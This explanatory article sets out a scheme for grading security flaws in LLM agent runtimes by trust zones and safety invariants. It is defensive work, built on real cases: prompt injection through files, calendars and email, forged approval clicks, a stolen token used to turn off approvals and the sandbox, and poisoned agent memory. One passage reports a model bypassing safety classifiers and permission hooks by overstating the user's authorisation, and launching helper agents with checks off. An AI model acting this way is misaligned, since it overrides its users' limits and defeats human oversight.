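# Grading the severity of security flaws in LLM agent runtimes by trust boundary and safety invariant

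## Agent runtimes, security flaws and what a severity grade is for

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. To make it do work, such as repairing a program or answering email, developers surround it with software called the agent runtime. The runtime assembles the text the model receives (its context), carries out the actions it requests (its tool calls), holds its credentials and records what it did. The model and the runtime together form an agent. Vendors divide the runtime differently. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, uses "harness" for the layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment, and cautions that a harness does not isolate anything by itself. The runtime as defined here includes the harness and the isolation, credential handling and logs around it.

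Agent runtimes have security flaws, as other software does. A runtime may hold the credentials for a company's code, mail and payments, so one flaw can give an attacker access to all of them while another reveals only a file name. A severity grade is a level (critical, high, medium or low) or a number that indicates how bad the consequences would be if someone exploited the flaw. To assign one, a grader has to know where in a runtime the damage can occur.

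### One tool call, from request to record

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser in a private repository. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that waits for a person to review it. It is not allowed to put code into production.

The runtime first assembles the context, a single body of text that holds the operator's standing instructions, the developer's request, descriptions of the available tools and any files the agent has read so far. The model reads the context and replies. The reply may include a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a request to run the test suite. At this point nothing has happened outside the model.

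The policy check comes next. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes permission rules that allow a call, block it, or require a person's approval first. In the default mode, a command the software recognises as deleting the working directory needs approval even if another rule would allow it. Anthropic calls this a permission gate, not a sandbox. The distinction matters for grading because the gate checks a command before it runs but does not restrict what the command does afterwards.

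The sandbox, the isolated environment in which the command runs, limits what the command can reach. Anthropic's lightweight version uses operating system features to restrict reading and writing to configured folders. It also sends network traffic through a proxy, which forwards requests only to listed domains. Code in this sandbox shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let the code escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel and provides a stronger barrier, but it is slower and takes more work to maintain.

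To open the pull request, the agent needs a credential for the service that hosts the repository. The simplest arrangement is to leave the credential inside the sandbox, where any command the model issues can read it. Anthropic recommends keeping it outside and having a proxy add it to the agent's requests, so the agent can use the credential without seeing it. Even read-only access to a code folder can expose passwords and cloud keys that developers have left in configuration files, so a grader who wants to know which secrets were within reach has to check more than the official credential store.

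When the command finishes, the runtime adds its output to the context, which the model reads before proposing the next call. Outside text can influence the model's decisions at this step. A test log, a web page or a stranger's email enters the same context as the developer's request.

Last, the runtime writes a record. Under OpenAI's guide, it should include at least the person or system that started the task, the agent's identity, the action and its destination, the approvals and policy decisions, and the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls the harness a natural point for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. The log's location affects how much anyone can trust it. In the isolation set-ups that Anthropic describes, Claude Code itself runs inside the sandbox, so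 hostile code in the sandbox might be able to alter a log kept there. The proxy outside the sandbox can keep a second log that such code cannot reach. A receipt is a record that people or other programs accept as evidence that a particular call or policy decision took place.

The three candidates for the top grade occur at different places on this path. Secret leakage occurs when a credential, key or protected data reaches a part of the system not entitled to it. In a sandbox escape, code or tool calls act outside the environment meant to contain them. A fabricated receipt is a record that someone accepts as genuine even though the action it describes did not happen, or did not happen as recorded.

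### Why a runtime cannot rely on the model

Suppose a file in the developer's repository contains an instruction for any agent that reads it to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The runtime places the file in the context like any other, and the model may follow the instruction. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The Frontier Model Forum calls this form indirect because the text arrives through material the agent retrieves. In the direct form, a user types the hostile text to override the operator's rules.

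Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with a query format that fixes in advance which part is command and which is data, so that no input can be run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such cure may exist for language models. A model has no separate channels for command and data, he explains, because it only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the text so far. Training a model to give priority to its operator, or marking outside text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism lacks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can persuade to use its privileges on the outsider's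 behalf. In practice, this means treating the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks drawn from public competitions. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% with fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against the strongest model from another developer, and in between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Even a rate of 0.1% is a problem at scale, because an attacker can send the same hostile email to many inboxes. If that rate carried over to real email, a message sent to a thousand agents would succeed about once on average. The attacks in the test were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can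 adapt.

Filters in front of the model offer limited protection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, so spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. One such email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, worked in half of OpenAI's trials. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service clerk whose employer caps the refunds the clerk can give, because some callers will certainly deceive the clerk. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reports that OpenAI has also said injection against AI browsers may never be fully solved.

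It is harder to establish how often injection does damage in practice. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put it first in its August 2026 list of risks to LLM applications. Yet Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger. OWASP's design advice applies in either case. It recommends building the system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model's output can reach.

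A model can also overstep with no attacker present. Anthropic found rare cases in its internal use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (the programs that run the policy check), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. The cause makes little difference to a runtime's designers, because a rule such as "no credential leaves the secret store in readable form" protects anything only if it holds whatever the model outputs. Such a rule is called a safety invariant, and software outside the model has to enforce it.

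### Flaws and incidents

A flaw is a defect in the runtime that would let someone break such a rule, and it exists whether or not anyone has found it. An incident is an event, and OpenAI defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that creates an unauthorised effect or could plausibly create one, so near misses count. One often occurs without the other. There is a flaw but no incident, for example, when a researcher reports a way out of a sandbox that nobody has ever used.

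An incident can also happen without a defect in the runtime's code. OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The vendor is approved and the sum is within the limit, so every component permits the payment. But the organisation never authorised the agent to enter into a contract. If the payment goes through, an incident has occurred because whoever set up the agent gave it more authority than the task required.

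Graders therefore judge incidents and flaws on different evidence. OpenAI's guide bases an incident's severity on the completed effect and on the "effective blast radius", the harm still possible after security controls are applied. Responders ask what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments are exposed. In the repository example, if a dependency policy blocks the hostile package, the agent has wasted some time and responders record an unsafe attempt but no unauthorised change. A flaw may not have had any effect yet, so its grader has to work out what an attacker could achieve. The grader can use a measure the guide offers for deployments, which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

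A grader applying that measure can underrate a flaw by giving too much weight to a human approval step. For example, an agent might summarise customer cases and draft replies that a person approves before they go out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and the data may have another way out.

### Severity and priority

Severity is how bad a flaw's consequences are if someone exploits it. Priority is the order in which people fix flaws, and it depends on severity, exposure, known exploitation and the effort needed to repair the flaw. For example, a runtime might have two flaws. One allows a full sandbox escape, but only through an optional component that a few customers run on isolated machines. The other shows the names of private files to any connected tool on every installation, and attackers are already using it. The escape is more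 severe, but the maintainers may still be right to fix the file name leak first. If working attack code for the escape appears next week, that raises its priority without changing its severity.

A maintainer who marks the escape "medium" because few people run the component misinforms those few people, who are the ones who need the grade.

Severity still depends partly on exposure. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same prompt injection may do little in a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions but cause data theft in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. A grade for a runtime flaw therefore means little without a stated configuration. The maintainer can grade the flaw for the default configuration, and each customer can adjust the grade for its own.

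### Who uses a grade

Maintainers use severity grades to set deadlines. Many projects commit to fixing critical flaws within days and allow weeks or months for lesser ones, so engineers rely on the grade to decide whether to drop other work. Inflated grades undermine this system because a team that treats every injection report as an emergency soon can't use grades to identify the real emergencies.

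In a bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers for the flaws they report, usually on a scale tied to severity. A higher grade means the company pays the researcher more, so the two will argue over it. These arguments are easier to settle when the grade depends on something both sides can check, such as whether a test credential left its store.

Customers use grades to decide what to patch. They know the least about the code, but they know best which credentials their agents hold and whether the sandbox is switched on. Their options also depend on who operates the runtime. A company that hosts its own runtime has to install the fix. If a provider runs the platform, the provider repairs the service and the customer narrows or revokes the access it has granted. OpenAI points out that stopping the agent may not be enough, because a token already issued to another service can stay valid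 after the task has ended.

These users can grade a flaw in two main ways. The first is to compute a numerical score from the flaw's properties, as in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The grader answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether a user must do something first and how much confidential data is at risk. A formula turns the answers into a number that can be compared across unrelated products. The second is to use a severity rubric, a table that describes kinds of flaw and assigns each a level without a formula. In a rubric for an agent runtime, the descriptions can refer to trust boundaries, the lines between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. A flaw that lets a credential cross from the secret store into the model's context might rate "critical" by definition,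 however the attacker caused it. Graders can compute a score without a map of the particular runtime, but the scoring questions were not written for systems that include a model an attacker can persuade. A rubric can cover credentials, sandboxes and receipts directly, but only after someone has decided where the trust boundaries are.

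## Drawing the trust zones and deciding whether a report crosses one

A trust zone is a part of the system whose contents and code get the same level of trust. Software or a person must check data and requests at each boundary between zones. To map the zones, the grader lists the assets and every source of input, groups the components by trust, draws the boundaries and names the check at each one.

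From here on, the example is an invented email and coding assistant. It runs on a developer's laptop, reads the developer's mailbox, answers routine messages, edits code in a private repository, runs tests in a container (a lightweight sandbox) and opens pull requests. It may write to people the developer already corresponds with, but it must ask before writing to a new address or running a command outside the container.

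### From assets to checks

The obvious assets are the credentials for the mail provider, the code host and the model provider, along with the mailbox, the code and the laptop. Graders are more likely to overlook the policy file and the log. Clawdstrike's *Threat Model*, which covers a pre-release security layer for agents, lists the integrity of remotely loaded policies and the authenticity of receipts as assets to protect. An attacker who can rewrite the policy file can make the checks approve any action.

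For each input, the grader asks who can write to it. Anyone who knows the developer's address can put text in the mailbox. Contributors write the files in the repository, strangers write the web pages and package documentation, and a tool's output contains whatever the tool has read. Less obvious inputs include the memory notes the model writes after reading mail, links that open the assistant's control page with settings already filled in, connections from other programs on the laptop to the assistant's network port, and clicks in the approval window.

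Two components belong in the same zone if control of one gives control of the other without a check in between. The orchestrator is the runtime's central program, which assembles the context, applies the policy and sends out tool calls. A plugin that runs inside its process is therefore part of the orchestrator, whatever its label. Control can also run in only one direction. For example, an administrator of the laptop can read the orchestrator's memory, but the orchestrator runs under a limited account and can't administer the laptop. A report therefore shows that an attacker can gain new control if the attack starts in the orchestrator and ends with administrator rights, but not if it goes the other way.

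Following the data helps the grader place the boundaries. Microsoft's *Reference data flows and threat models for security evaluations* treats each step in a data flow as a potential security boundary and control point. If the grader can't name the check at a step, either a check is missing or both sides of the step belong to the same zone. The example assistant has nine zones.

| Zone | What it holds | Check on what enters |
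|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Incoming mail, web pages, outsiders' code and documentation | None, since anyone can write here |
| Model context | Instructions, requests, tool descriptions, memory notes, everything the agent has read | The orchestrator marks where each item came from and removes known credentials |
| Orchestrator | Context assembly, policy and dispatch of tool calls | The policy check on each proposed call; a login for anyone who connects |
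| Sandboxed tools | The container, with a working copy of the code | Only calls that passed the policy check |
| Host | The laptop, its files and its other programs | The container's isolation; approval for commands outside it |
| Secret store | Tokens for mail, the code host and the model provider | A proxy attaches a token to a permitted request and never returns it |
| Outside services | The mail provider, code host and model provider | A list of permitted destinations; the limits of each token |
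| Log | Tool calls, policy decisions and receipts | Only the orchestrator and the proxy can write |
| Human approver | The developer, through the approval window | The window shows the exact action, and the answer must come from the developer |

The check on the model context is weak because marking text as outside material does not stop the model from following it. Anything in the context also goes to the model provider, so a token that enters the context has already left the laptop.

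Designers often leave the approver off the trust-zone map because a person seems to need no check. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a July case in which Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but did not verify that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could forge the click and have the assistant read the user's mail and documents. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical where the user had told the assistant to act without asking. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw the same month in six coding assistants, in which symlinks (files that point to other files) can be used to bypass approval.

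### Whether to trust the model

The table puts a boundary between the model context and the orchestrator, which treats the model as untrusted. A designer could instead have the runtime treat whatever the model proposes as the developer's own wish. The context and the orchestrator would then form one zone, and the only remaining boundary would be where outside text enters. Every successful prompt injection would cross that boundary. Because no reliable check exists there, every runtime would have a flaw that its maintainers could not fix. The flaw's grade would also change with each new model, even if the runtime stayed the same.

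If the boundary sits after the model, an injection counts as crossing it once it leads to a tool call that gets past a check meant to stop it. That check is ordinary software, so maintainers can fix it and testers can get the same result each time they run a test. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* recommends this arrangement for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. An enforcement layer uses fixed rules to allow each call, deny it or refer it for approval, instead of relying on guardrails that the model might interpret inconsistently.

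OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps, follows a similar principle. Its *Security trust model* tells operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to consider the model last, on the assumption that someone can manipulate it. One of the project's advisories applies this principle to a tool that let the agent change the settings of its gateway, the server that runs the assistant. A manually maintained list named the settings the model was not allowed to change, but it did not keep up with new settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, a manipulated model could then make lasting changes that affected command execution and credential forwarding. The advisory describes the guard as a "model-to-operator trust boundary". The report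 counted, even though it began with a manipulated model, because a specific check had failed.

A drawback of distrusting the model is that the check examines only the call, not the reason for it. Suppose a hostile email gets the example assistant to send a confidential contract to one of the developer's regular correspondents. The policy allows mail to that person, so the contract goes out even though every check works as designed. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, argue that prompt injection becomes an authorisation bypass once an agent combines private data, untrusted content and the ability to act on outside services. The example assistant has all three. Here a grader can't report a failed check but can report a missing one, such as a rule that blocks confidential attachments after the agent has read a stranger's mail.

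### Published maps

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, written for an open-source layer that enforces policy on agents, has four boundaries. They separate the agent from humans, other agents, tools, and the platform's control plane (package registries, release pipelines and audit systems). Microsoft considers the agent-to-tool boundary the most dangerous because a bypass there can run code or take data out. The document gives an example and the main defences for each kind of threat in STRIDE, a standard checklist that runs from spoofing to elevation of privilege.

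The map has no separate boundary around the secret store or the host, so a leaked token and a deleted system file would both fall at the agent-to-tool boundary. A grader would need finer zones to tell them apart. The map also has a boundary that the example assistant lacks. If the assistant started a helper agent and passed it a credential, the map would need a tenth zone.

Microsoft also lists configurations in which the toolkit doesn't enforce these boundaries. If nobody loads a policy, the toolkit allows every action. A program that imports the toolkit without configuring it can appear to be governed when it isn't. A tool registered under an unexpected name can bypass rules that match on names. The security company Periculo found these gaps in an outside test. They show why the last of the five steps matters, since a grader who copies the vendor's diagram without confirming that each check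 is switched on may describe boundaries that the customer's system doesn't enforce.

Clawdstrike's map relies mainly on the tool boundary, which the document calls "the enforcement boundary". Its guards inspect tool actions and runtime events, but the software does not by itself intercept every request a program makes to the operating system. If a permitted program later does something harmful, stopping it may therefore depend on the operating system's permissions, which Clawdstrike assumes the operator has kept to a minimum. The document also treats local environment variables and command-line options as trusted operator input. That is reasonable unless a tool loads environment variables from a file in the repository, because an outside contributor can then write to a trusted input. Clawdstrike accepts signed receipts, but not readable logs, as proof of integrity.

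OpenClaw has the widest trusted zone, with one boundary around each gateway. Anyone who logs in to the gateway is a trusted operator. A session key directs messages to the right conversation but isn't a security boundary between users. Anyone who can message an agent that has tools shares the agent's authority to use them. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (early 2026 version) adds that plugins run inside the gateway's process and count as trusted code, and that workspace memory files count as the operator's own state. Operators who don't trust one another need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating system accounts or on separate machines.

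The trust zone has grown. In May 2026 OpenClaw described a personal assistant with a single user, and by September it also supported a team whose members trust one another. The newer version offers named roles for teammates, but OpenClaw describes them as collaboration guardrails, not isolation. By default, an agent that runs outside the sandbox can read every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. A company that moves from one user to ten therefore puts ten people's conversations in one zone, and a report that one colleague can read another's conversations will not count as a vulnerability.

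### A zone drawn in the wrong place

Many programs on a personal computer accept connections only from the same machine, to keep outsiders from connecting. But a browser on that machine runs code from whatever site the user visits, so a web page can open a local connection. A browser tab therefore belongs in the zone for untrusted content, even though it runs on the host.

In the OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-25253 (a CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability), OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from a link and immediately connected to it, sending the user's stored access token. depthfirst, the security company that reported the flaw, explains in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that the token alone would not have helped an attacker much against a gateway that listens only locally. But the gateway did not check which website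 had opened a connection, so the attacker's page could reach it through the victim's browser. One visit to a malicious page was enough for an attacker to take over the assistant and run commands on the computer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 (high) and notes that restricting the gateway to local connections did not prevent the attack.

The stolen token also let the attacker turn off the approval prompts and the sandbox, with no need to break out of it. The token carried administrator rights, and the interface that accepted it controlled both the prompts and where commands ran. A diagram might show the approver, the container and the host as separate zones, but a single credential opened all of them. When grading the worst case for such a flaw, it makes sense to treat zones that share a credential as one.

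The project fixed the flaw by making the control page ask for confirmation before connecting to a new gateway address, which closed one path into the zone. Less than a month later, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described a separate flaw caused by the same mistake. The gateway explicitly trusted local connections more than others. It did not limit password guesses from the same machine, and it approved new devices from there without asking the user. Any website could therefore guess a weak password and take control of the agent. The OpenClaw team rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix within a day.

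### The triage test

Once the trust zones are mapped, a grader can decide whether a report counts before deciding how severe it is. A report counts if it shows an attacker getting from one zone into another, either past a check that should have stopped them or at a point where the map requires a check and none exists. Surprising behaviour alone is not enough. The grader needs to establish where the attacker starts and with what powers, where the effect occurs, which check failed or was missing, and under what configuration.

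Suppose four reports about the example assistant arrive. In the first, a hostile email makes the assistant summarise the whole inbox in rhyme. The model has misbehaved, but the effect stays in the model context, so the report does not count. In the second, an email gets the model to propose sending source code to a stranger, and the approval window appears as it should. This is an attempted attack, and the check worked. The third report shows a boundary bypass, in which the source code is sent without approval because the policy checked the recipient's display name but not the address against the list of known correspondents. In the fourth, a reporter logged in as the laptop's administrator has read the mail token from the orchestrator's memory. Although a credential leaked, the report fails the test because an administrator could already do that.

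OpenClaw's reporting rules contain much the same test. The project asks reporters to demonstrate an impact tied to its documented trust boundaries and to state that the report does not depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway. A reporter who claims that one part of the software detects dangerous commands less well than another must show a concrete way past a login, an approval, a list of permitted commands or a sandbox. Otherwise the project files the finding as hardening, meaning a worthwhile improvement that does not repair a vulnerability. A flaw in March 2026 met the standard. It let a command skip the approval step by abusing the list of commands that OpenClaw considers safe, and OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026) records its score as 8.8.

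### OpenClaw's exclusions

OpenClaw closes several kinds of findings without action. Some assume the attacker already has powers such as write access to the gateway's settings or memory files. Others mistake an ordinary feature for a security control. For example, a reporter may notice that a session key doesn't authenticate anyone, or that a logged-in operator can read chat histories, but both behaviors are intended. OpenClaw also excludes findings that depend on set-ups its documentation advises against, including exposure to the public internet and gateways shared by people who distrust one another. A few findings don't apply to the software, such as a missing signature check on a Discord message path that doesn't exist in the code.

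The project has narrowed its exclusion for prompt injection. The policy from early 2026 excluded all "prompt injection attacks", while the later trust model excludes only injection "without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass". The later wording is better for grading. Under the older one, a maintainer could have rejected the report about unsafe setting changes because it began with an injected prompt, even though a guard had failed.

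Exclusions let maintainers dismiss reports in which the attacker gains no new power. For example, an attacker who can already edit the configuration file that tells the assistant which commands to run gains nothing new when the assistant runs the attacker's command. The volume of such reports has grown with automated scanners. OpenClaw, which has no budget for paying reporters, cites AI-generated findings as the reason it gives low priority to reports without reproduction steps and a demonstrated impact. A written policy can also help before a report arrives. *not a security issue* (2026) describes an automated review of the download tool curl that found a bug, noted that the user would have to run curl with an attacker's options, and filed it as a quality problem because curl's policy excludes such cases. The review produced less noise than comparable runs on projects without a written policy.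 The comparison is informal, but a link between the policy and the lower noise is plausible because a scanner can't apply an unwritten exclusion.

A vendor can remove a risk from its vulnerability count by declaring a zone trusted. OpenClaw does this with its memory files, reasoning that anyone who can edit them has already crossed the operator boundary. That is true of a person with an account on the machine, but not of the agent, which can write to its workspace after reading a stranger's message. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) summarises an experiment in which other researchers used multi-step attacks to plant lasting backdoors in the agent's local workspace. The attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even with models that resisted single-message injection well. The explanation given is that existing defences don't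 track where the content of sensitive files came from. The example assistant's map avoids the problem by placing memory notes in the model context, where they get no more trust than the mail the model was reading when it wrote them.

Default settings create a similar difficulty, because once a vendor removes a check, bypassing it can no longer be reported as a vulnerability. In February 2026, depthfirst described OpenClaw as asking the user before it ran dangerous commands. By September, the documented default for a single trusted operator let commands run on the host without approval prompts, which the OpenClaw project called intentional. A hostile message that leads to a command on the host under that default bypasses no approval step, but the same chain of events would count as a vulnerability in a configuration with a working one. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot)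 May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* argues more broadly that OpenClaw keeps no enforceable boundary between untrusted input and privileged tools. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, but the default settings support its point.

A grader can guard against this by testing the vendor's declaration that a zone is trusted. The declaration is justified if every route into the zone starts with someone the vendor trusts or passes a working check. The settings file on a well-kept single-user machine may meet that standard. A memory file that the agent fills from incoming mail doesn't, so a report that uses that route deserves a grade even if the vendor's policy excludes it.

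### When a vendor calls the behaviour intended

A dispute in February 2026 depended on this kind of declaration. The browser security company LayerX examined Claude Desktop Extensions, MCP servers that users install in Anthropic's desktop application with one click. The extensions run outside any sandbox, with the user's full privileges. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which a user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to fetch and run outside code. Claude passed them from the calendar connector to another extension that could execute commands, and the code ran on the computer without a confirmation prompt. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum score of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. In its view, no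 legitimate task requires passing calendar text to a program with such powers without the user's explicit consent at least once.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model". Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic regards these extensions as local development tools that users choose, configure and grant permissions to. A spokesperson said that the attack works only if the user has deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised the same caution as with any third-party software. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal researcher, said that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to be productive, but that their providers don't see themselves as responsible for users' security if that data is compromised. Paz called for a shared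 responsibility model that defines who secures which layer.

The two sides largely agree about what happened. On the nine-zone map, text moved from untrusted content to the host, and an approval prompt should have checked it on the way. Anthropic argues that the user accepted the risk by switching the prompt off. LayerX's stronger point is that the user agreed to each tool separately and was never asked about sending one tool's output to the other. Someone who installs a calendar connector and a command runner on different days may never consider the combination. Anthropic's defence is a good answer to the claim that its code failed to enforce a permission, but a weaker answer to the design question, because only the runtime has information about both tools at once and it had no rule about the flow between them. The label "zero-click" also needs some qualification, since the victim had to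 ask Claude to deal with the calendar.

The security company OX Security reported that user-controlled input could lead to command execution through the local transport of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the channel by which an application starts a tool server on the same machine. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. The MCP project's security page explains that the application launches the server itself and both may run with equivalent privileges, so the project does not count an attack by one on the other as a vulnerability. This reasoning is sound when the application's owner chooses the command that starts the server, but not when a product built on MCP lets an outsider influence that command. In August 2026, researchers at Novee Security presented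 two flaws in Claude Code through which people without access to a repository could trigger the agent and expose secrets in automated build systems. Anthropic answered that the software worked as designed, according to *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026).

A vendor that classes a finding as "intended behaviour" will not issue a fix, but its customers still have to decide what to do about the exposure. A company that runs both the calendar connector and the command runner can draw its own boundary between them, record the LayerX finding as a crossing for that configuration, and remove one of the tools. If it runs only the calendar connector, the attack has no route to the host, so the company doesn't need to grade the finding for that configuration.

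## Turning safety invariants into severity levels

A report that passes the triage test shows that an attacker got from one zone into another. The flaw's severity depends on what the attacker gained, which the runtime's safety invariants define in advance.

### Writing an invariant that can be tested

Microsoft has long used a similar method to decide which Windows flaws deserve a security update. The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018) describes a draft policy under which Microsoft asked whether a flaw violated "a promise made by a security boundary" or by a security feature the company had committed to defending, and whether the flaw was severe enough to fix. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted researchers to know what to expect when they reported a flaw. The current *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* keep both questions and give each boundary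 a one-sentence goal. For example, one goal is that a user cannot read or alter another user's code and data without authorisation.

A sentence like this identifies an actor, a forbidden effect, something to protect and an exception. "The agent handles secrets safely" has almost none of these, so nobody could show that the agent had violated it. "The model never reveals a key" is more specific, but the model's behaviour varies from run to run, so a tester could send a thousand hostile emails without extracting a key and still not know whether the rule holds. A single counterexample can disprove a rule enforced in software, as in Microsoft's FIDES, which labels content by trust and confidentiality and checks the labels before each tool call.

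AegisAgent's *Security Model* (2026) contains several testable guarantees for a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls. For example, when a person approves an action, the software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of that exact action, then computes it again just before execution. If the two hashes differ, the action doesn't run. A tester can check this by getting approval for one action and substituting another. The document also lists what the product does not guarantee, including the correctness of the customer's policies. Graders need that list too, because harm that a badly written policy permits doesn't break any of AegisAgent's guarantees.

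Microsoft also separates boundaries from "defence-in-depth" features, which make an attack harder but can't reliably stop it. By default it issues no security update for a bypass of these features, because the attacker must also exploit another flaw or trick the user. The Windows prompt that asks an administrator to confirm a system-wide change is one of these features. An older Microsoft document, *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, did not count a way around that prompt as a vulnerability.

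In the example assistant, a filter for injected instructions and the model's training to ignore them are both defence in depth, so getting past either does not by itself break an invariant. But the approval window may be the only check between a manipulated model and a command on the laptop, so the nine-zone map treats it as a boundary.

### Four invariants for the example assistant

The first invariant is that secrets stay in their zone. No token may leave the secret store in a form that anyone can turn back into the token, except when the proxy attaches it to a permitted request. Mail and private code may enter the context because the model has to read them, but they may reach an outside recipient only where the policy allows it. To test the invariant, a researcher can put a dummy token in the store, feed the assistant hostile mail and code, and search the context, the log and the outgoing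 traffic for the dummy, including encoded copies.

Code must also stay in its sandbox. Anything that runs in the container may read, change or contact only what is inside it or what the operator has listed. A tester can compare the laptop's files before and after a run, and can plant a file on the laptop to check that the container can't read it. For writes, NVIDIA recommends a stricter rule. The operating system should block writes outside the workspace unless the user approves them, and should block writes to known sensitive paths even with approval.

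A tool call may take effect only if the policy permits it for the person behind the request. If the policy requires approval, the developer must have approved that exact action. AegisAgent's approvals also expire and work only once. Repeating an action can cause harm even without an attacker. For example, a runtime could pay an approved invoice twice. Trajectory IR, an engine that executes agents' tool calls, lets only one worker claim a call, so two workers can't both carry out a write that is unsafe to repeat.

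Finally, every tool call and policy decision, including a refusal, must leave exactly one accurate record, and every record must correspond to such an event. A tester can check this by comparing the log with the calls that reach the container and the proxy. The comparison has to cover contents as well as totals, because a forged record can replace a deleted one. Ardur, which governs agents and collects evidence of their actions, lists another failure: a verifier that treats missing evidence as success. AegisAgent blocks a high-risk action if it can't write the audit record.

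An accurate record can describe a harmful action. AgentBoundary, a specification for receipts, has a threat model that excludes injections leading to malicious actions the policy permits. The receipt is accurate in that case, so a grader has to look for the fault in the policy.

### Starting levels

The scheme below is a proposal. A flaw starts at critical if it defeats a control that other checks in the runtime depend on. It starts at high if it breaks an invariant but the harm is confined to the data or action involved. It starts at medium if the breach is limited or needs another flaw to do harm, and at low if a check fails but no invariant is broken.

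| Zone the attacker's effect reaches | Secrets stay in their zone | Code stays in its sandbox | Actions need authority | Records match what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model context | High: a token enters the context | – | – | – |
| Orchestrator | Critical: an attacker can read the secret store at will | Critical: an attacker turns the sandbox off | Critical: an attacker changes the policy or forges approvals at will. High: one call skips a check | – |
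| Host | Critical: sandboxed code reads usable keys. High: it reads other private files | Critical: sandboxed code changes files or runs programs on the host. Medium: it learns only file names | Critical: a command runs without the required approval | – |
| Outside services and recipients | Critical: a stranger gets a usable token. High: a stranger gets private mail or code | High: sandboxed code contacts a blocked address | High: a message or pull request goes out without the required approval | – |
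| Log | Medium: a token appears in a log that only the developer can read | – | – | Critical: a later check accepts a forged receipt. High: an attacker deletes or alters a record. Medium: false text appears that no check relies on |

A flaw that fits several cells takes the highest level. If it fits none, the table may be incomplete, so the grader shouldn't assume that the flaw is minor. Apache Magpie, a framework of agent skills for software maintainers, has a procedure for such gaps. The person handling a report checks whether the flaw violates a claimed property and whether a disclaimer covers it. If the rules give no unique answer, the report gets the label "MODEL-GAP" and goes to someone more senior or better placed to decide.

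The table has no column for availability, so an email that only crashes the assistant breaks none of the four invariants. Assay, a security tool for agents, also gives denial of service less weight than integrity. Treating availability as less important is reasonable for an assistant on a laptop but not for an agent that runs a hospital's appointment system. That agent's maintainers would need a fifth invariant to cover availability.

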